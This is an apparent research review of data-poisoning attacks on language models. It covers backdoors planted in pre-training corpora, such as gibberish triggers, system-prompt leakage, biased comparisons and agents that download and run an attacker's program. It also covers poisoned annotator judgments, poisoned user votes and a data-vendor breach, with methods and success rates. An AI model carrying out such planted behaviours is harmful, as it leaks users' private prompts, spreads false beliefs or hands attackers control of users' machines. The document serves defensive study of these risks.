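Search engines do return this kind of material. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, and trained coders marked those that supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked pages because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Language models that read the pages did better, but the best reached an F1 score of only 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are propaganda with the share of propaganda pages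 that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) The study covered search results, not chatbots, so it makes the search explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it for NewsGuard's test.

Propaganda also gets into the web collections that developers train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages, mostly from large public web datasets. Tilde used blocklists to remove domains linked to propaganda, including sites banned in the European Union, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then automatically sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including many accurate ones about the same subjects.

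## The case that poison in pre-training data survives in chatbots

Poisoning a pre-training corpus achieves little unless the effects of the poison survive post-training. If they do, securing the curated post-training datasets is not enough to secure the chatbot.

The attack works only if the model learns the behaviour from a very small share of its training text, shows it in a conversation format that the attacker has never seen, and keeps it through SFT and preference training. Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to test this on models trained from scratch. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors by fine-tuning pre-trained models. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such backdoors could outlast safety training, but they used large amounts of malicious data at a stage that a web publisher can't reach.

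### How the experiment worked

The team used the published code for OLMo to train models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. It trained each model on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, about 5% of a full OLMo run. In the main experiments, the attacker's text made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens. The team tested each of four attacks on a separate set of models and trained unpoisoned models for comparison.

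Pre-training is expensive, and the team appears to have trained each combination of poison and model size only once. It planned to release 105 saved models, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Without repeat runs, small differences between models could be due to chance.

Every model then went through the same clean post-training, which followed Meta's recipe for Llama 3 and had no reinforcement learning stage. SFT used conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, to make the models helpful, and preferred answers from HH-RLHF to make them safe. DPO used the same two datasets.

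The poison consisted of short invented conversations in the chat templates of five models other than OLMo. OLMo marks conversation turns with reserved tokens, which ordinary web text doesn't produce, so even an attacker who knew its template could not have published an exact copy. Before post-training, the poisoned models could reproduce the imitated templates perfectly. The harder test was whether the planted behaviour would also appear in OLMo's own template.

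In two of the attacks, the poison used prompts from OpenAssistant or HH-RLHF, which the team also used for clean training. This doesn't fit an attacker who knows nothing about post-training. It is hard to tell whether the overlap helped the attacker. Familiar prompts might help the behaviour carry over, but the clean data also taught the models to answer that kind of prompt properly. The team did test these attacks with prompts from other collections.

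### Gibberish

The first attack makes a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website owner might want this, because a trigger hidden in the site's pages would stop chatbots from producing anything useful with their content. In each poisoned conversation, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with a different string of random characters.

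To test the attack, the team added the trigger to ordinary instructions and used another model, Llama 3 8B, to measure the perplexity of each answer. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a given model. The team counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was over 100, meaning roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%.

After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers had about the same perplexity as those of unpoisoned models. The poisoned and unpoisoned models also did not differ significantly on standard benchmarks.

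The gibberish result is the clearest evidence in the paper that poison can survive post-training, but gibberish is unusually easy to plant because a model can output random characters whatever the request is. The attack also does limited damage, since someone has to get the trigger into the model's input and the user can see at once that the answer is useless.

The team then repeated the whole process with less poison:

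| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% at every model size |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect compared with unpoisoned models |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect reported |

The team ran this series only for gibberish, its most effective attack, because pre-training is expensive. The other attacks may need much more than 0.001% poison. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, but one million might be enough if the outcome depends on the amount of poison rather than its share.

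### Leaked prompts

The second attack makes the model repeat everything in its prompt when the trigger appears. This could reveal the hidden instructions that companies often give a chatbot before the user's first message, along with any private information in the conversation. In the poisoned conversations, the user asked a question followed by the trigger, and the assistant replied by copying the question.

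Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt leaked. They found the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in the same order in the prompt and the answer, allowing for gaps, and divided its length by the prompt's. The paper prints one answer, which a model gave before post-training, that leaves out 15 of the prompt's 39 words. Counting words instead of tokens, that answer would score about 62%, although the paper calls it an exact copy of the prompt.

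The attacker could try up to ten times with each prompt, and the team kept the highest score. For comparison, the team tried to extract prompts from unpoisoned models with a request handwritten for that purpose. This baseline is demanding because a working backdoor could still leak less than a good request to an unpoisoned model.

The backdoor caused less prompt leakage than the handwritten request in the 604-million-parameter model, but more in models with over a billion parameters. Its advantage also grew with repeated attempts. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning in general. In the version published in 2025, they limited the claim to prompt leakage and suggested that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the other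 attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated both the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks in *Train Once, Answer All*. They generated the poison with the original team's code, but trained a newer model, a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on 210 billion tokens. They planted both backdoors in the same model with different triggers, at poisoning rates of 0.1% for prompt leaking and 0.01% for gibberish. Each trigger produced its intended behaviour, and without either trigger the model behaved much like an unpoisoned one.

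Bordt and Pawelczyk tested their model straight after pre-training. Their results make it more likely that models learn these behaviours from a small share of web text, but they aren't a second test of whether the behaviours survive post-training.

### Biased comparisons

The third attack, belief manipulation, has no trigger. It is meant to make the model favour one product over another or accept a false comparison, such as the claim that Europe is larger than Africa. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 questions for each of their 100 comparisons, and two answers to each question, one favouring each side. They used 40 of the questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. They chose the favoured product at random, but for facts they always favoured the false answer.

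After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. This measure doesn't show how often a chatbot would recommend the product. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing "Pear cake is better than apple cake" and a 1 in 20,000 chance of writing the reverse. An attack promoting pear cake would count as successful, even though the model would nearly always write something else, perhaps that both cakes are delicious.

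The poison was also very repetitive. Forty questions for each of 100 comparisons make 4,000 conversations, and each would have to supply 25,000 tokens to fill the attacker's share of the corpus. The sample the team prints is only about 20 words long, so the models must have trained on each conversation hundreds of times. A real attacker would need far more varied text to get the same amount past a duplicate filter.

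Graf and colleagues found that the poison persisted much less when they repeated this test. They used three pairs of brands, wrote their own questions and answers, and trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then applied clean SFT, using the chat and safety parts of the Olmo 3 SFT data, but no DPO. The table gives their results for poison written as chat transcripts, at a rate of 0.1%. Each figure is how many percentage points more often the model preferred the attacker's brand than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

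| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before SFT, the poison had a similar effect at every model size. SFT removed more than half of the effect in the smallest model and over 85% in the two largest. The remaining differences in those two are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because the unpoisoned models' scores after SFT ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%. At 1.3 billion parameters, poison that didn't label the question and answer had even less effect, changing the score by −0.3 points after SFT.

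The amount of poison doesn't explain why the two teams' results differ. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million tokens of poison about a single pair of brands, while Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million tokens over 100 comparisons, or about one million for each. The newer SFT data may have been better at overriding the bias. Model size could also matter, although the trend in the table suggests that the effect would fade more in larger models. Neither team tried the other's post-training data on its own models, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

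Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that three of the four attacks persist, but they count any measurable effect as persistence, and the effects vary widely in strength. The case that poison survives in a finished chatbot is much weaker for biased comparisons than for gibberish.

### Harmful requests

The fourth attack makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues built the poison from harmful questions and unsafe answers. They tested the finished models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

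The attack didn't make the models measurably less safe, apparently because they never learned the behaviour reliably, even before SFT and DPO. The result is therefore weak evidence that clean post-training protects against this kind of poison. The trigger did often make the models' answers incoherent.

This attack requires more capability than the others because a harmful answer has to address the request and make sense, while a model can produce gibberish or copy a prompt without understanding it. The team thinks the attack might need a higher poisoning rate or a more capable model. Its models had trained on too little text to hold a conversation well, and the small amount of poison was not enough to teach them.

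### Small models and short training runs

Training on only 100 billion tokens left all the models much weaker than fully trained ones. Across eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51%, compared with 63% for the original OLMo model of that size. Even the original 1-billion-parameter model did better, at 56%. Zhang and colleagues consider their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. That claim is more convincing for gibberish than for harmful requests, where the outcome depends heavily on how well the model converses.

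The experiment is also a poor guide to the effect of model size. The smallest model averaged 47%, only four points below the largest, which has more than ten times as many parameters. But every model trained on the same amount of text, which was about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, recommends about 20. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that the larger models had too little training data by this standard, and that none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

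A longer training run could make the attacks stronger or weaker. A more capable model might learn behaviours that these models couldn't, and at a fixed poisoning rate, more training text also means more poison. But models can forget what they learned early on. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted individual batches of text at different points in training, much of their effect faded as training continued. Zhang and colleagues scattered their poison at random through the corpus, so it kept appearing until the end of training. Poison that appeared only near the start of a long run might have less effect.

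*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about extrapolating from short runs. Its experiments used OLMo-style models poisoned with gibberish or sudden changes of language, and measured the damage at several points during training. The relationship between the poisoning rate and the damage changed as training went on. A test at 5% of a full run may therefore overstate or understate the effect on a finished model, and it is hard to know which.

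Post-training has also become more extensive. Recipes such as Olmo 3's now include RLVR, which Zhang and colleagues did not use. Hu and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments on models that run commands, and some of their backdoors survived it too. In 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* listed whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training as a question for future research.

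Zhang and colleagues suggest a way for large developers to test directly whether poison survives in chatbots. Developers could plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates during a large pre-training run, then check which ones still work in the finished model. The test would not necessarily need a separate run. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten experiments in a single run, changing 1.8% of the training data in total, and found little effect on the model's overall performance. A commercial developer could use the same approach to test its own post-training, which outside researchers cannot reproduce.

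## Poison in pre-training data and models that run commands

A command-line agent is a language model that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. If a user asks for a list of every file that changed this week, for example, the agent writes the command that produces it. A poisoned agent that runs an attacker's command could give the attacker control of the user's machine, which is a more serious harm than a poisoned chatbot printing gibberish.

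Hu and colleagues tested whether someone who can only publish web pages could plant such a command. They kept all the post-training data clean, so their experiment is compatible with the claim that outsiders can't reach it.

### How the team trained its agents

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each was trained on a single pass through 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of those tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens in the runs with less poison, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that Graf and colleagues set as the target for an attacker who posts comments.

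Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent. The main SFT data was half terminal commands and code, and half general material such as chat, mathematics and science. The team added safe answers from HH-RLHF and took its DPO pairs from the same dataset. In RLVR, the model wrote one answer to each command-line task, and an automatic check scored it.

These stages were small by current standards. The team used about 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for RLVR, each less than a tenth of the Olmo 3 figure. It repeated the SFT data five times and the RLVR tasks ten times, which partly makes up for the small size but adds no variety. Training on 100,000 tasks might remove a backdoor that survives training on 200.

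The team did each main run three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Three model sizes, two kinds of poison and two triggers give 12 combinations, so there were 36 poisoned models. The team also trained one unpoisoned model of each size. Repeating the runs is an improvement on Zhang and colleagues, who appear to have done each run only once.

### Showing a behaviour and stating it as a fact

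An attacker can poison the data with examples of the behaviour they want or with text that states the behaviour as a fact. In the Little Wenbury example, the attacker could write a transcript in which a user mentions the village and a chatbot recommends pear cake. They could instead write an ordinary article reporting that everyone who visits Little Wenbury eats pear cake, and the model would have to apply that fact by itself when someone asked about the village.

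In the agent experiment, the shown poison was full transcripts in which an agent produced the attacker's command after the trigger. The stated poison was ordinary text that presented the trigger and the command as belonging together. The command downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

The team tried each kind of poison with two triggers. One was a rare string. To imitate an attacker getting it into the agent's input, the team attached a short passage containing the string, such as a log excerpt or a chat message, to an unrelated task. The other trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's own request.

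These are the average success rates for the 4-billion-parameter models after the last stage of post-training:

| Poison and trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, natural trigger | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Stated, rare trigger | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Shown, natural trigger | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Shown, rare trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For both triggers, poison stated in articles worked far better than transcripts of an agent running a suspicious command. This is bad for defenders, because the articles are also harder to filter out.

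Hu and colleagues suggest that shown poison teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while stated poison teaches it a belief that those conversations never correct. Their results don't fully support the overwriting claim. The models trained on shown poison almost never produced the command even before SFT, so the behaviour may never have transferred from the imitated transcripts to the test format. Shown poison can work for simpler behaviours, as it did in the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks on chatbots.

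An earlier paper, *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), compared stated rules with shown examples and found that the statements had little effect. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice. They left questions about particular parts of the body out of these conversations, but included statements that the model should answer them. Over 20 repetitions, the statements moved the model in the intended direction, but the effect was only comparable to raising its chance of agreeing to help from 1% to 3%. In a separate task with models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters, the effect grew surprisingly little with size.

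Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Meinke and Evans trained the model on statements together with examples that contradicted them, whereas the agents' clean data contained nothing about the trigger and so never contradicted the poison. The agents also only had to reproduce an exact command that appeared thousands of times in their training data, while the chatbot had to turn a general rule into a new behaviour. Poison written as statements may therefore be much weaker when the clean data covers the same subject.

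Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give better evidence that documents can teach beliefs. They fine-tuned models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One model then used the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Such beliefs usually held up when another model argued against them and when the fine-tuned model reasoned at length before answering. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were brittle.

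A link between a trigger and a command doesn't contradict anything a model has already learned, so it may be one of the easier things to teach. However, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on documents about the false claim, rather than scattering the documents through a web corpus and then training on clean data. Their work therefore shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not that it explains the agents' behaviour.

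### What counts as a success

The study's best-known figure, 92.7%, is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. For someone who makes a request once, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate of 50.9%. The difference matters more for the rare trigger, where the rate falls from 10.5% with 32 attempts to 1.8% with one.

The successes with the rare trigger were concentrated in a small number of requests. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Among those requests, roughly one attempt in six succeeded.

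An attacker is more likely to reach 32 users with different requests than one user who repeats the same request 32 times. With a 1.8% chance for each user, the attacker would have about a 44% chance of at least one success. The published figure of 10.5% therefore overstates the risk to a single user but understates the chance that a patient attacker eventually succeeds against at least one user.

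The team counted any answer that contained the command as a success, even if the agent only mentioned it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then checked samples of the successful answers from models trained on stated poison. It judged that 98.5% of the commands with the natural trigger and 93.7% with the rare one would have worked if someone had pasted them into a terminal. Each test covered only one answer, not a longer session in which an agent reads the results of its commands and continues.

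The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is partly due to the tasks, because the team tested the two triggers on different ones. The natural trigger appeared in 995 requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program is often reasonable. The rare trigger appeared in 1,000 tasks such as searching files or checking disk space, where an agent has much less reason to download a program. The team had also removed any request to download or install something from these tasks. The rare trigger might have done better in setup requests, and the natural trigger worse in the other tasks.

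The backdoor also worked on file paths the models had not seen in the poison. The 92.7% comes from 982 paths that appeared in no poisoned document. After SFT, the rates were 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from the poison. The models had learned to respond to a general kind of path, so a developer could not disable the backdoor by blocking the exact paths in the poison.

### From pre-training to the finished agent

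The team measured the backdoor after each stage of training. These are the averages for the 4-billion-parameter models trained on stated poison:

| After | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
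| RLVR | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

SFT greatly increased the success rate, although the SFT data contained no poison. Before SFT, the models had not learned the conversation format and scored about zero even on ordinary terminal tasks. SFT taught them to answer requests with commands, which probably let them act on what they had already learned from the poison. The results from the three seeds fit this explanation. With the natural trigger, success rates ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before SFT and from 83.8% to 97.7% after it.

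A developer who tested a model right after pre-training could therefore miss the backdoor. One of the 4-billion-parameter models would have looked almost harmless at that point, but every model with this combination of poison and trigger was badly compromised by the end of training.

DPO made almost no difference, but it isn't a demanding test, because it used pairs of safe and unsafe chat answers, which have little to do with writing commands. RLVR was closer to the agent's job, and it lowered the average any-of-32 rate in five of the six combinations of trigger and model size. The exception was the natural trigger in the largest models, where the backdoor was strongest. Most of the reductions were small compared with the differences between seeds.

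None of these stages was designed to find or remove a backdoor. An automatic check can penalize the attacker's command only if the model produces it during training, and the clean tasks did not include the trigger.

### Larger models were more vulnerable

With stated poison, the success rate rose with model size for both triggers. The table gives the any-of-32 rates after RLVR, with the lowest and highest rates across the three seeds in brackets.

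| Parameters | Natural trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The trend is convincing for the natural trigger, since even the least affected 4-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than any smaller model. It is less convincing for the rare trigger, because the ranges overlap and three seeds are too few to measure the increase precisely. Shown poison succeeded too rarely to reveal a trend.

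All the models trained on the same amount of text, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The larger models were more vulnerable even though they had less text per parameter. Even the largest model had enough data by the Chinchilla rule, unlike the largest model in the chatbot experiments.

Part of the increase may reflect general ability, because an attack counts as successful only if the model reproduces an exact command. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* avoided this problem in its pre-training experiments by planting a switch from English to German, which is easy to detect and depends much less on the model's ability. The result for agents is still worrying, because commercial agents are much better than these models at writing commands, so lack of ability is unlikely to protect them.

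### Clean models and ordinary requests

The unpoisoned models did not produce the attacker's command in any test. This rules out ordinary training data as the source of the command, although the team trained only one unpoisoned model of each size.

The poisoned models almost never produced the command without a trigger. The team gave them 300 ordinary terminal requests, and no model produced the command after any stage of post-training. For the rare trigger, the team also repeated the test tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier. In these tests, models trained on stated poison produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and models trained on shown poison never produced it.

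The appendix reports no matching control for the natural trigger, such as the same setup requests with a different kind of file path. Without one, it is hard to tell how narrowly the models learned the trigger. A model might also produce the command for some setup requests with unrelated paths, which the 300 ordinary requests would not necessarily reveal.

After pre-training, the poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on five standard benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. After each later stage, they wrote the correct command for an ordinary request as often as the unpoisoned models did. A developer who relied on these scores would have no reason to suspect the finished agent.

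### Smaller amounts of poison

An attacker might struggle to get 500,000 documents into a corpus, so the team also tested much lower poisoning rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with stated poison and the rare trigger, using a single seed. After RLVR, the any-of-32 rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three main seeds. The three averaged 10.5%, so the drop between 0.1% and 0.01% poison looks larger than it would for a typical seed.

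The lowest poisoning rate corresponds to 2,500 documents. The 1.4% result means that 14 of the 1,000 test requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Across all attempts, about 22 of 32,000 answers (0.07%) contained the command. The same requests without the trigger never produced it, so the model probably had a weak backdoor.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The model with 2,500 poisoned documents did slightly better than the one with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in single runs. A second set of tests, with the trigger at a random place in each request, gave 1.7% and 0.4%. This confirms the difference between those two models, but a new training run with the same amount of poison could give a different result.

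Further single runs with stated poison and the rare trigger show how large this noise might be. The team trained the smaller models on less text to match their size, using 15 billion tokens for the smallest and 40 billion for the middle one. The table gives the any-of-32 rates after RLVR, with a dash where the team reported no such run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
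|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle model was far more vulnerable than the largest one. It was also more vulnerable than all three models of its size in the main runs, which reached at most 9.4% with about ten times as many poisoned documents. The shorter training run may have helped the attack, or this seed may have been unusual. Either way, a single run at a low poisoning rate doesn't reliably show how much poison an attacker needs.

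With 250 poisoned documents, the natural trigger had a success rate of 0.0% at all three model sizes, and with 2,500 it had no effect on the finished agents at the two smaller sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by contrast, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant simpler behaviours. The team did not test the natural trigger in the largest model with any amount between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so the attack that worked 92.7% of the time might need nearly all of that poison or only a small fraction of it.

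### Limits of the experiment

Commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate was still rising with model size, but they could not afford to test this. Commercial training runs are also much longer. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, gives some reason to think that backdoors can survive longer runs. Its developers planted harmless triggers that made their models switch language, and the triggers still had a high success rate after pre-training on trillions of tokens, although an exact command may be harder for a model to retain than a change of language.

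The agents also went from pre-training to SFT without mid-training, so their training data contained poison until shortly before SFT. Mid-training could add a long stretch of different text after the poison. In Olmo 3, it is as long as all of the pre-training in this experiment. Mid-training might weaken the backdoor, unless its web pages also contained poison. Hu and colleagues list its effect as an open question.

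Every attack in the study planted one fixed command. The team did not test commands that adapt to the user's system, or a coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw suited to each program it edits. Such behaviours could be harder to plant, because the model can't simply memorise them, but they would also be harder to stop. Developers can limit the damage from a fixed command by running agents in isolated environments, requiring a person to approve risky commands, or using a classifier to check each command before it runs. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code could get past all three.

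## The case that post-training data is open to attackers too

Developers curate data by selecting and checking it after they receive it, so curated data can still be written by strangers. Much post-training data comes from sources the developer doesn't control, including contractors, chatbot users, public datasets and other companies' models. An attacker who can't get into the developer's own systems might be able to poison the data through one of these sources.

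The suppliers control different parts of a training example, which limits what each of them could plant:

| Supplier | Controls the prompt | Controls the answer | Controls the rating or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotator | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Yes, for preference data |
| Chatbot user | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer trains on votes |
| Publisher of a dataset | Yes | Yes, unless the developer replaces it | Yes, for preference data |
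| Another company's model | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Seller of RLVR tasks | Yes | No | Yes |

### Hired annotators

An annotator who compares answers can deliberately choose the wrong one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether this could plant a backdoor through RLHF. They followed the procedure behind HH-RLHF, in which one person writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model and picks the less harmful one. In their attack, a malicious annotator writes harmful requests that contain a trigger, then picks the more harmful answer. If the attack works, the finished model refuses most harmful requests but complies with any that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering existing judgments.

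The poison has to pass through two stages of training. The judgments first train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model was easy to poison. This table shows how often one with 7 billion parameters gave the safer of two answers the higher score:

| Share of judgments poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
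| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering only 212 judgments, or 0.5%, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on other prompts didn't fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

The chatbots were much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and at both sizes the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had altered about 5% of the judgments, or roughly 2,100. Altering 3% was enough when reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker. Altering 3% was also enough when the attacker targeted a single topic, but that backdoor worked poorly on other harmful requests.

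Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical for a real attacker. They suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

The 5% figure is harder for an attacker to reach when more people do the work. If the 6,400 annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference did equal shares, about 320 of them would have to collude to reach 5%. In the team of 29 that *Cheems* describes, two would be enough if nobody checked their work. Rando and Tramèr assumed no checks for malicious labels. Requiring three annotators to agree would make the attack harder in a team of any size.

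The attack also requires annotators to write the prompts, because the trigger goes in the prompt. A developer who supplies the prompts and asks only for judgments would block this version. The attack further requires the developer to reuse the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr assumed.

However, the result may overstate how well models trained with DPO are protected. The attack weakened when the reward model was used to train the chatbot, and DPO uses no separate reward model.

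### The Mercor breach

An attacker can break into a data vendor's systems instead of getting hired. Mercor, a start-up then valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a security breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

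The hacking group TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to collect login details. According to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*, the group first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, to steal the credentials of someone who published LiteLLM's updates. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes in March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The extortion group Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken Mercor's data, though Nolan reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained it.

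Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data. Clubic lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded video interviews. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen data also appeared to include identity documents and face and voice biometrics. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

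Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. The breach doesn't seem to have put off investors. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business but was in talks to double its valuation.

Nolan describes a theft and mentions no tampering with training data, so the incident should not be counted as a poisoning case. It is still relevant because several rival developers relied on the same supplier. Intruders who can copy training data can sometimes change it too, depending on which accounts they control, but it is unclear from the reports whether these intruders could. The digital signatures that the NSA and its partners recommend would reveal such a change only if the supplier had signed the file before the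 change.

The theft could also make later attacks easier. Developers rely partly on secrecy to stop outsiders from imitating their post-training data. Clubic reports that AI laboratories fear the exposure of labelling procedures and selection criteria more than that of personal data. Someone with a contractor's identity documents and voice recordings might also impersonate that contractor.

Another attack went through LiteLLM in October 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company had accidentally published a file containing a key in May, then removed the file without cancelling the key. The attacker used the key to distribute another version of LiteLLM that stole login details. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

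### Ratings from chatbot users

Many chatbots let users give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could teach a model something false through these votes, even though users can't write the answers.

In one attack, a malicious user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. The model has to produce the false statement sometimes, so that the user can reward it, but not every time, because training would then have little left to change. The user hopes the model will later make the same claim when someone asks an ordinary question.

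Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The team trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of answers. The team then tested the model on two-option and open-ended questions.

| Planted behaviour | Two-option questions | Open-ended questions |
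|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Rose from 5% to as much as 65% | No success at this amount of poison |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No success at this amount of poison |
| Insecure program code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and their results for false facts were much less alarming. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model answered as it had before the attack. In a preliminary test with 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers, but few attackers could supply half of a developer's feedback.

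Insecure code was easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, so the votes only had to change which way it tended to write it. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make chatbots recommend pear cake over apple cake than to make them treat Little Wenbury as real.

Adding honest votes diluted the attack less than one might expect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of two-option questions. However, the honest examples were mostly about other subjects. On a real service, people who knew the correct answer might also vote against the false one.

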